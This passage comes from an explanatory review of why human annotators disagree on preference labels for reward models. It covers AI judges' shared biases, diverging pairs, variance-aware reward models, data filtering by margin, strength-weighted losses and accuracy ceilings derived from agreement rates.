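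Across all items, a held-out person agreed with the other raters more than the original AI judges did on every criterion, though the difference for code readability was not statistically significant. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent improvement over the original judges, which included GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo.

### Agreement between judges

AI judges often agree with each other more than they agree with people. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude judge about 3,000 comparisons that visitors to LMArena had voted on. With ties excluded, each pair of judges agreed 94 to 96% of the time, while each judge matched the visitors' votes 83 to 87% of the time.

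Part of the difference comes from the treatment of ties. The higher rates cover only pairs on which each judge gave the same verdict whichever response came first, and these are mostly pairs that both judges found clear. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with each of the other two judges 66% of the time and with visitors 64% of the time. The difference was larger for GPT-3.5 and Claude, which agreed with each other 68% of the time and with visitors 54% and 53% of the time. Visitors also make careless mistakes, so two judges that always recognised the better response would always agree with each other but not with every visitor's vote.

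Shared biases can also make AI judges agree. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, so they must have agreed on the worse answer in at least 19. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in only two.

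The same kind of bias can make judges agree on pairs that divide people. Suppose two responses are equally good overall but one is much longer, and half of people prefer each. Two people then agree 50% of the time. If two judges each independently pick the longer response 90% of the time, they agree with each other 82% of the time, but each agrees with a randomly chosen person only 50% of the time. Estimating the quality gap from the judges' agreement would give 2.2, when the true gap is 0. Adding more judges with the same bias would only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

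AI judges may share biases because language models are built in similar ways. Zheng and colleagues suspect that judges prefer responses in a particular position because of their training data or because they process text from left to right. Either cause could affect judges from different companies.

This makes agreement between AI judges a risky substitute for human measurements of the gap. To improve RMB, Zhou and colleagues had two large models judge each pair ten times and gave more weight to pairs on which the 20 verdicts agreed. The weighted benchmark was no better at predicting which reward models would select good responses in practice, though it should have been if agreement identified the wide gaps that Brocai and Becker consider most informative. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the weighting made the benchmark too easy. It may also have favoured pairs on which the two models shared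 a bias.

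## When people disagree although the responses differ clearly

Suppose half of the annotators see a quality gap of 3 in favour of response A, and the other half see a gap of 3 in favour of response B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator picks their group's favourite 95% of the time. Two annotators from the same group agree 91% of the time, and two from different groups agree 9% of the time. Both kinds of pair are equally common, so the overall agreement rate is 50%, the same as for two equally good responses.

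Collecting more votes doesn't help tell the two cases apart. A randomly chosen annotator picks A half of the time in both, so the vote should split about evenly however many people take part. A reward model that fits the votes will give the pair a margin of 0 and match half of the choices, while a predictor given each annotator's group would match 95%.

Groups of unequal size also produce misleading margins. If 70% of annotators belong to the group that prefers A, then A wins 68% of the votes and two annotators agree 57% of the time. The calibrated margin is 0.76, although every annotator sees a larger gap.

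Ratings of preference strength can help distinguish these cases. With the earlier threshold of 2 for "much better", annotators would rate one response "much better" 24% of the time when the two are equally good, but 74% of the time in the two-group case. Frequent strong preferences on both sides therefore suggest a diverging pair.

### How common diverging pairs are

Zhang and colleagues searched for such pairs in two datasets, using every annotator's label instead of the majority choice. Each MultiPref pair has four labels, each marking a tie, a slight preference or a significant preference. The team found that 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged, meaning that annotators preferred different responses and at least one of those preferences was significant.

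The other dataset was HelpSteer2 before NVIDIA filtered it. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the team treated a difference of 1 between two responses as a slight preference and any larger difference as a significant one. In this dataset, 24% of the pairs diverged.

This definition is broad, because a pair counts as diverging even if one annotator significantly prefers A and another only slightly prefers B. Under a stricter definition, where at least one annotator must significantly prefer A and at least one must significantly prefer B, 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

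Random error could produce numbers like these. Suppose every pair has a gap of 1, nobody calls a tie, and four annotators use the threshold of 2 for a significant preference. Then 54% of pairs would count as diverging under the broad definition and 11% under the strict one, although all four annotators see the same gap. In practice, gaps vary between pairs and thresholds vary between annotators, so this doesn't prove that the observed cases are errors, but the counts alone can't rule out that they are.

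Zhang and colleagues base their main argument against random error on reading the pairs. They identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, and could assign several causes to one pair.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
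| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claimed inability to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

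One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response used 356 words to discuss the factors to consider, and the other used 53 to say that it depends on the person. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a kind of database). One response described itself as a reliable server, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

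Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste and not annotator error. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because they inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and looked for them only in pairs on which annotators disagreed. Most pairs of responses differ in length, including many on which everyone agrees. To show that length causes disagreement, a study would need to find larger differences in length in the pairs on which annotators disagree than in those on which they agree.

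### Reward models and AI judges on diverging pairs

A reward model that captured these divisions would give evenly split pairs small margins. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The models gave diverging pairs margins similar to those of high-agreement pairs, in which no annotator rejected the majority's choice.

The similarity is only partial for a model trained on the combined HelpSteer2 scores. It predicted an average difference of 1.57 points on high-agreement pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators considered tied. For diverging pairs, the average was 1.22 under the broad definition, about halfway between those figures, and 1.34 under the strict one.

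Small margins did not help identify diverging pairs. The Bradley–Terry reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49 at identifying them, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

One cause may be the common practice of training on majority votes, which gives a 3–1 split the same label as a unanimous vote. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. If every individual label is included, the calibrated margin is 0.41. If the labels are majority votes from large panels, the direct answer wins almost every time and the margin becomes very large.

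Using every label made Zhang and colleagues' reward models less confident, but the models still could not identify diverging pairs. Using every label also would not solve Gârbacea's problem, because a language model trained to maximise the score benefits from even a small margin and so may learn to give everyone direct answers.

AI judges were similarly decisive. Zhang and colleagues showed a judge each pair of responses, allowed it to declare a tie, and recorded how often it picked a winner.

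| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverging, broad definition | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverging, strict definition | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The MultiPref results are evidence against random error on close pairs as the main cause of disagreement. If most diverging pairs were close, the judge should have called ties about as often as it did on pairs that people considered tied, but it called them less often. The responses must usually have differed in some way that affected the judge, even if only in length. The HelpSteer2 results support the same conclusion less clearly.

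The judge also consistently favoured one side of these disputes. When one response complied with a request and the other refused, the complying response won 68% of the time and lost 18%. When both refused, a response that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time, while one that plainly stated an inability to comply lost 71% of the time. On ambiguous prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, and requests for clarification averaged 6.94.

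These habits can affect published rankings. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 50 prompts most likely to divide people in WildBench, a test in which an AI judges responses to real users' requests. For 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. For six others, a model asked for clarification, and the judge preferred another response in five of these cases. The team recommends removing such prompts because keeping them penalises developers for following a consistent policy, such as refusing whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe. The judge's choices may still match those of most people.

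### Different weights on the same criteria

People can see the same strengths and weaknesses in two responses and still prefer different ones. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organised answer, so it is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked. The other refuses and mentions the legal risks, so it is safer.

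Suppose the full answer leads by 4 on helpfulness and trails by 4 on safety, and each annotator judges the overall gap as a weighted average of the two. Someone who puts seven eighths of the weight on helpfulness sees a gap of 3 in favour of the full answer (7/8 × 4 − 1/8 × 4 = 3). Someone with the opposite weights sees a gap of 3 in favour of the refusal. If half of the annotators are of each kind, they agree on which response is better overall 50% of the time. If they were asked only which response is safer, they would agree 96% of the time.

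In Dai and colleagues' main procedure, crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. For comparison, the team had responses from the first round of the project labelled with a single overall preference.

| Question | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected, assuming two options |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |
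| Which is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Which is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |

In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

Annotators may disagree because they weigh helpfulness and safety differently, but people with identical weights could show the same pattern. In the example above, the two differences cancel for anyone who weighs helpfulness and safety equally, so that person has to guess. Disagreement also fell only from 38% to 31% for helpfulness and 33% for safety when annotators answered a separate question about each.

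Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, estimated how often criteria conflict. They had GPT-4o judge which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. The pairs came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset and from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the same project as Safe RLHF. At least two principles favoured different responses in only 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, the principles either agreed or gave no guidance.

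When principles conflicted in Anthropic's data, annotators most often favored rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and least often favored being helpful or obedient. No principle won every conflict, which could be because annotators weigh principles differently or because they make mistakes.

### Three explanations and their evidence

The simplest explanation of disagreement is that annotators make random errors on close pairs. If so, developers can average the errors out by collecting more labels. The OpenAI researchers reached 95% agreement after discussion, which supports this explanation, since discussion can correct an oversight more easily than it can change someone's values.

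Buyl and colleagues also found that when the principles that applied all favoured the same response, annotators still chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. If these were independent errors, two annotators would agree on these pairs only 59% and 75% of the time. However, GPT-4o may have made some of the apparent errors, and annotators may have cared about something that the 21 principles omit.

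People may also disagree because they have *stable differences in values or taste*. Gârbacea points out that experts may want precise terminology where beginners want a plain explanation, and that some people value an admission of uncertainty while others want a confident answer. None of them is mistaken, and averaging their choices hides what the minority wants.

If differences between annotators are stable, people should agree with themselves more than with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports this pattern for ratings of how similar two responses are. Annotators rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. Every new rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale, whereas two different annotators were that close 78 to 84% of the time. However, annotators rated similarity rather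 than preference, and a one-point tolerance is generous.

A third possibility is that many annotators have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, base this argument on sixty years of survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave to the same questions at another time. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot that depends on the wording or on whatever comes to mind.

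Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses out of 100. They found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 44 of the changed ratings, all for identical text. They judged that 25 reflected no real attitude, 14 a preference formed on the spot, 4 a mistake such as careless reading, and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. Those proportions describe only ratings that had already changed, so they don't show that most annotations reflect no real attitude.

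The researchers also examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons of equivalent requests, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inconsistency is more than random error, because the less consistent half of annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did. This evidence is not decisive, because the scale stops at 100, so random mistakes on a very harmful request can only lower its rating. Their evidence against inattention is stronger, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. They accept that comparisons with a clear difference in quality probably reflect stable preferences. A person's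 ratings can also change a lot without changing which of two responses they prefer.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed the swap only 9% of the time. One participant had picked an answer explaining that Lucifer's name comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

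Wu concludes that annotators construct preferences during the task. But annotators may have missed the swaps only because people don't remember unfamiliar text well, particularly as the page did not show the two responses side by side. Someone could forget which answer they chose and still choose it again.

### Data that would separate the explanations

If two people agree on a pair of responses 50% of the time, the explanations predict different results when each person judges the pair more than once.

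| Test | Random error | Stable differences | No settled preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person judges the pair again | Same choice about 50% of the time | Same choice 91% of the time in the two-group example | Choice often changes |
| Researchers change the order or wording | No consistent effect | Little effect | Choices shift in a consistent direction |
| Researchers examine the person's choices on other pairs | No consistent taste | The same taste recurs, such as for short answers | Little consistent taste |

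Asking the same people to label the same responses again would be the most direct way to identify stable differences between them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68.0% of their choices, well below the two-group figure. Repetition alone cannot separate random error from the lack of a settled preference, because both make people change their answers. To separate them, researchers would need to vary the order or wording and see whether choices move in a predictable direction.

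Repeated labels also cannot show whether people have different values or have understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" might mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could repeat their own choices perfectly. Asking about each quality separately, or interviewing annotators about what they meant, would reveal the difference.

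Few preference datasets include repeated items, but existing data could support the last test in the table. MultiPref's annotators labelled about 225 examples each, so researchers could check whether a person who favours short answers on some pairs also favours them on others.

### Scores with a mean and a variance

Some newer reward models predict both a mean and a variance for each response, to distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. The mean represents how good people find the response on average, and the variance represents how much their views differ.

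Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on all the individual labels. It assumes that the difference between two responses varies across annotators along a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curve until the predicted share of each label matches the annotators' labels.

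When two responses have equal means and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and almost no significant preferences. With a standard deviation of 3, it predicts 13% ties and 62% significant preferences, half of them for each response. An ordinary reward model would give a margin of 0 in both cases.

On MultiPref, this model predicted individual choices about as well as the Bradley–Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%), but it was better at identifying diverging pairs, scoring 0.615 against 0.458. Although 0.615 is still far from reliable, the improvement suggests that some disagreement has a cause visible in the text other than random error on close pairs. If such error were the only cause, the ordinary margin should have identified diverging pairs well.

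The strength ratings are important here, because choices alone cannot determine the variance. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain why. In a model of this kind, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means differ by 1 and the square root is 1, 84% of people prefer A. If both figures are 3, the answer is still 84%. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes none of the predicted choices, so no quantity of votes can reveal the true scale.

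Their solution is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which state whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of judgements place a response above 0 and 50% place it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% place it above 0 and 50% place it above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. Two thresholds are enough because they give two equations for two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation.

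In the experiments, the extra labels came from another reward model or an AI judge. Models trained on MultiPref with these labels reached 78 to 82% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley–Terry model. But the Bradley–Terry model had no access to the extra labels, so much of the gain may come from the information about quality in those labels, which stronger models supplied. On PPE, a benchmark of human preferences, one model trained with the extra labels scored 58.2% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%.

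The source of the labels also affects what the variance means. Fang and colleagues took a single score for each response from the other model and checked whether that score passed each threshold. These labels contain no information about how people differ, so the variance they help determine may partly measure how hard the score is to predict. Threshold labels from several people per response would tie the variance more closely to human disagreement.

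## Whether training on clearer pairs gives better reward models

For a fixed number of preference pairs, very close pairs make a poor training set, and a mixture of close and clear pairs seems to work at least as well as clear pairs alone. Discarding close pairs that annotators have already labelled also leaves less data, and the two studies that measured how this affects reward-model accuracy found no improvement.

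### Training sets with different levels of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the OpenAI summary pairs that more than one annotator had judged. One set had the pairs with the highest agreement, one had those with the lowest, one had a spread of agreement similar to that of the original data, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested the models on another 1,267 random pairs.

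The model trained on the spread learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy, while the one trained on the lowest-agreement pairs learned most slowly and finished clearly behind the other three. When annotators split 11 to 11, naming either summary the winner is arbitrary, so many labels in that set carried almost no information. Close pairs may still be useful, because a label recording the even split could have trained the model to give both summaries similar scores.

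It is less certain that training on the spread is better than training on the highest-agreement set. The test pairs were a random sample of the same data, so they had about the same mix of agreement levels as the spread, which gave the model trained on the spread an advantage. Gooding and Mansoor also note that the random set had nearly the same mix, so any difference between the models trained on the spread and on the random set is probably mostly chance.

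They also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

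Gooding and Mansoor conclude that reward models learn different aspects of quality from pairs with different levels of agreement. But the spread and random models differ by 0.34 on factual consistency despite their similar training sets, so much of the variation in the table could be due to chance. Averaged across the four qualities, the random model scored highest (0.63), and the spread and highest-agreement models tied at 0.57.

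The researchers then used each reward model to train a small summarising model, and measured how many words and phrases its summaries shared with human-written ones. The set with a spread of agreement levels gave the best results, and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst. The highest-agreement set brought no improvement on two of the three measures, perhaps because a reward model learns only superficial signs of quality from clear pairs.

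The Bradley–Terry model gives a reason to expect pairs of intermediate difficulty to be the most useful. Suppose quality depends on one feature, such as the number of errors, and the reward model has to learn how much that feature matters. The information in one label is then proportional to

gap² × p × (1 − p),

where p is the chance that an annotator picks the better response. This is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at a gap of 5. Labels on close pairs are mostly chance, while labels on very clear pairs are so predictable that they teach little. The best pairs in this example are those on which two annotators agree about 85% of the time. Real reward models have to learn many features at once, so they also need pairs that differ in different ways.

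### Dropping pairs that already have labels

Stiennon and colleagues tried several ways of filtering the full summary dataset, and most made their reward models less accurate. In one test, they separated labels using a confidence threshold set for each annotator. Low-confidence labels improved accuracy less than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the annotators who agreed least with others didn't help either. They report no figures for these tests.

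This is compatible with Gooding and Mansoor's result, because they compared sets of equal size, whereas Stiennon and colleagues compared a full dataset with a smaller, clearer subset of it. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) cite the OpenAI team's estimate that doubling the summary data raised accuracy by about 1.1%. A filter that discards half of the pairs must therefore improve accuracy by roughly that much just to offset the lost data.

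Random label errors also do less damage than one might expect. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Random reversals mostly shrink reward margins without changing which response scores higher. If 80% of labels favour response A and 30% of all labels are then reversed, 62% still favour A, so a reward model can still learn the right order from enough pairs.

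Shen and colleagues also compared training on random pairs with training on the same number of pairs whose two responses differed more in content. The more distinct pairs often helped a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference to models with a billion or more. However, two responses can differ in content and still be equally good, so this is only a rough test of the quality gap.

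*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) scored responses against lists of requirements and trained language models on the pairs whose scores differed most. Performance fell sharply when the researchers discarded the 90% of pairs with the closest scores. They infer that some harder pairs are worth keeping, but the smaller dataset alone could explain the fall.

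### The case for selecting wide margins

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue for filtering from the Bradley–Terry model. If a pair had labels from a very large number of people, a share p of them would favour the better response, and the loss would be

−p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d),

where d is the reward margin. With a single label that favours the better response, the loss is −log σ(d). The two differ by (1 − p) × d. Lin and colleagues square this error, average it over all pairs, and write the result as

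(variance of p + (1 − average p)²) × average d².

The first factor is small when p is high and similar across pairs, so they recommend training on pairs with large and consistent margins.

The argument has two weaknesses. Splitting the average into two factors is valid only if p and d are unrelated, but the Bradley–Terry model calculates p from d. Selecting wide margins also increases the second factor, which rose from about 2.8 to 4.5 in the selected data for one of their models. Without the split, the squared error for a single pair is 0 at a margin of 0, peaks at 0.08 at 1.3, and falls to 0.02 at 3. This is a reason to prefer very clear pairs to moderately clear ones, but not to discard the closest pairs.

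The argument also leaves out the labels that favour the worse response. When p is 0.8, one label in five is of this kind, and over many such pairs the average loss from one label per pair equals the loss with unlimited labels. One label per pair therefore adds noise but no systematic error, and more data reduces the noise.

Lin and colleagues trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and used it to calculate a margin for every pair. They trained new reward models on the 40 to 90% of pairs with the widest margins, and others on random subsets of the same sizes. To check whether pairs with wider margins were clearer, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the original label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the widest margins and on fewer than half of those in the fifth with the narrowest.

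Filtering left accuracy on the test set about the same but raised what the paper calls calibrated accuracy. This is the average of σ(d) over the test pairs, where d is the margin, positive when the model scores the chosen response higher. But this figure rises whenever margins grow. Suppose a reward model is right on 70% of pairs and every margin is 0.5 in size. Its calibrated accuracy is 55%. Multiplying all its scores by four raises the figure to 65%, although the model makes the same choices and is now overconfident.

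The stronger evidence comes from language models trained with these reward models. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred their responses to the ones people had chosen in the test data.

| Language model | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset with wide margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

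The gains over random subsets are 6 to 9 points, with each figure based on 512 test prompts. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the table reports results for the best subset size for each model. Results also seem to vary between training runs, since training Mistral on a random 60% of the data beat training it on the full dataset by more than 4 points. Performance fell when the filter kept less than about half of the data. Lin and colleagues suspect that the remaining pairs taught an oversimplified preference.

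Some of the benefit may come from removing mislabeled pairs rather than close ones. When the team trained on the pairs with the smallest differences, accuracy fell below 50%, whereas training on near-ties should leave it around 50%. Many of those pairs may therefore have had labels that the first reward model contradicted. This could happen if the team sorted pairs by the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, instead of by the absolute difference that the paper defines.

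*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested the effect of removing preference pairs when an independent reward model disagreed with their labels. Removing them improved results on almost all benchmarks for two language models. Both models were trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs to train a language model without training a separate reward model.

Lin and colleagues' results conflict less with OpenAI's findings than they first appear to. Neither team found that filtering made reward models more accurate. For Llama 2, a random 40% of Lin and colleagues' pairs worked as well as the full set, so they had more data than they needed in at least that case. The teams also measured clarity differently. OpenAI's filter keeps pairs where an annotator confidently picked the wrong summary, whereas a reward model trained on many other labels can often detect such mistakes.

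### Using preference strength in the loss

Developers can also keep the close pairs and tell the reward model which pairs are clear. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues subtracted a number m from the reward margin before calculating the loss:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response − m).

The value of m was larger when the annotator stated a stronger preference. In the large version, m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better or unsure". The small version used a third of these values. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the usual loss is 0.13, but with m = 3 it is 1.31, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The table shows the helpfulness model's accuracy on pairs of each strength.

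| Training loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No m | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small m | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large m | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The gain is at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and half a point overall. Qin and colleagues used strength ratings from GPT-4 instead, and accuracy on Anthropic's test data rose by a similar amount, from 60.8% to 61.7%.

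The method also makes reward margins harder to interpret. Suppose 90% of people choose the same response and all their labels have m = 3. The best-fitting reward margin is then 5.1 instead of 2.2, and a margin of 5.1 would normally correspond to more than 99% agreement. Touvron and colleagues saw scores move towards the extremes and warned that this could affect reinforcement learning.

Meta dropped the margin term, m, from the reward model's loss for Llama 3 because the improvement it gave shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta still filtered out pairs with similar responses.

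For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA multiplied the usual loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. This has the same effect as showing the model each "much better" pair three times. Meta's version instead requires a wider lead for stronger preferences by subtracting a margin, m. If the model scores the better response 1 point higher, the loss at the highest strength is 0.94 with multiplication and 2.13 with Meta's version at m = 3. Wang and colleagues found that multiplication worked better than either the usual loss or Meta's version, and they used it again for HelpSteer3-Preference. It is also consistent with OpenAI's finding that less confident labels are less useful but still worth including.

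*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) objects that both methods rely on numbers that developers pick by hand, with no model of how people choose between "slightly" and "much" better. It proposes learning those numbers from the data.

### Learning from relative strength

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid choosing such numbers by using only the order of the strengths. Their method puts several preference pairs in a group, sorts them from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the reward model to give them margins in the same order. For a group of two, training maximises

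e^s / (e^s + e^w + 1) × e^w / (e^w + 1),

where s is the margin on the pair with the stronger preference and w is the margin on the other. If s is 2 and w is 0.5, the result is 0.46. If they are the other way round, it is 0.14. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary pair with a margin of 0, which comes last in every group and so encourages the real margins to be positive. With only one real pair in a group, the method is identical to the usual Bradley–Terry training.

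Strength ratings and response times may not be comparable between people, so the method can compare each annotator's pairs only with one another. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, which has four labels per pair. They gave the reward model one of the four choices, picked at random, and tried four ways of ordering the pairs:

- how far the four annotators agreed, with slight preferences counting half
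- whether the annotator called the preference slight or clear
- how quickly the annotator finished, compared with the same person's times on texts of similar length
- a random order, as a control.

The table gives averages over 30 training runs. The MultiPref figure for agreement comes from training on half of the data.

| Strength signal | MultiPref test accuracy | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
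| None (Bradley–Terry) | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Agreement of four annotators | 75.4% | 55.6% |
| Stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |
| Response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Random order | 72.2% | 47.7% |

Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped on both tests. The 0.6-point gain from stated strength on RewardBench 2 was not statistically significant. Response time did no better there than a random order, possibly because annotators spent part of that time writing justifications. The gains in the MultiPref column are larger than they should be, because the Bradley–Terry model was trained for too long to get its best score on that test. It reached 74.2% with two passes through the data instead of three.

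The agreement signal uses four people's labels for each pair, while the Bradley–Terry model was trained on only one. The extra labels alone don't explain the gain, because using the same agreement scores as target probabilities in the ordinary loss added only 0.5 points on RewardBench 2, which was not significant. The method matched the Bradley–Terry model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs, but at four labels per pair it needed 2.8 times as many labels. A developer with a fixed budget might do better by labelling more pairs once each.

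### Removing close pairs from the test

Filtering can appear to improve a reward model when it has only made the test easier. Suppose half of the test pairs have a quality gap of 0.5 and half have a gap of 3, and a reward model always picks the better response. It matches 62% of annotators' choices on the close pairs and 95% on the clear ones, or 79% overall. Removing the close pairs from the test raises the same model's score to 95%.

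Developers can easily filter the test pairs by accident if they filter a dataset before dividing it into training and test pairs. For example, if NVIDIA's method has removed the disputed pairs from a dataset, reward models will have higher accuracy on it than on the unfiltered data. To find out whether filtering the training data helps, developers need to test every model on the same pairs, as Gooding and Mansoor did.

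The choice of test pairs can even change which model scores best. In Meta's experiment, the small version of m did slightly better across all pairs, while the large version did slightly better on the clearest ones. Clear pairs are useful for comparing models because fewer of their labels are due to chance, but testing only on them will miss any improvement that a model has made only on close pairs.

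## How accurate a reward model can be when people disagree

A reward model can match a person's choices more often than another person does, because it can learn which response most people prefer, while any one person sometimes sides with the minority. Many researchers treat the human agreement rate as the limit on a model's accuracy. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) made this its main hypothesis for software that labels the mood of tweets. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, called the claim common and rejected it based on simulations.

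A reward model's maximum possible accuracy is at least the rate at which two annotators agree, and it can be more than ten points higher. Some work on preferences still treats the agreement rate as an upper bound. Lv and colleagues had three experts compare each pair of research reports and found that two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. They called this rate a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on the labels. Their own model reached 65.7%, and they concluded that most of its remaining errors came from ambiguous pairs.

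### From agreement to the ceiling

Let q be the share of annotators who choose the more popular response in a pair, so q lies between 0.5 and 1. The best possible predictor always picks the popular response, and it then matches a randomly chosen annotator with probability q. The accuracy ceiling, M, is therefore the average of q over all pairs. The agreement rate, A, is the average of q² + (1 − q)². If d stands for q − 1/2, then

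M = 1/2 + average of d,

A = 1/2 + 2 × average of d².

Since d is never more than 1/2, 2d² is never more than d, so A cannot exceed M. The square of an average also cannot exceed the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √((A − 1/2)/2). Together, these facts give

A ≤ M ≤ 1/2 + √((A − 1/2)/2).

| Agreement rate | Lowest ceiling | Pairs that produce it | Highest ceiling | Pairs that produce it |
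|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 10% unanimous, 90% evenly split | 66% | All split 66 to 34 |
| 63% | 63% | 26% unanimous, 74% evenly split | 75% | All split 75 to 25 |
| 73% | 73% | 46% unanimous, 54% evenly split | 84% | All split 84 to 16 |
| 80% | 80% | 60% unanimous, 40% evenly split | 89% | All split 89 to 11 |

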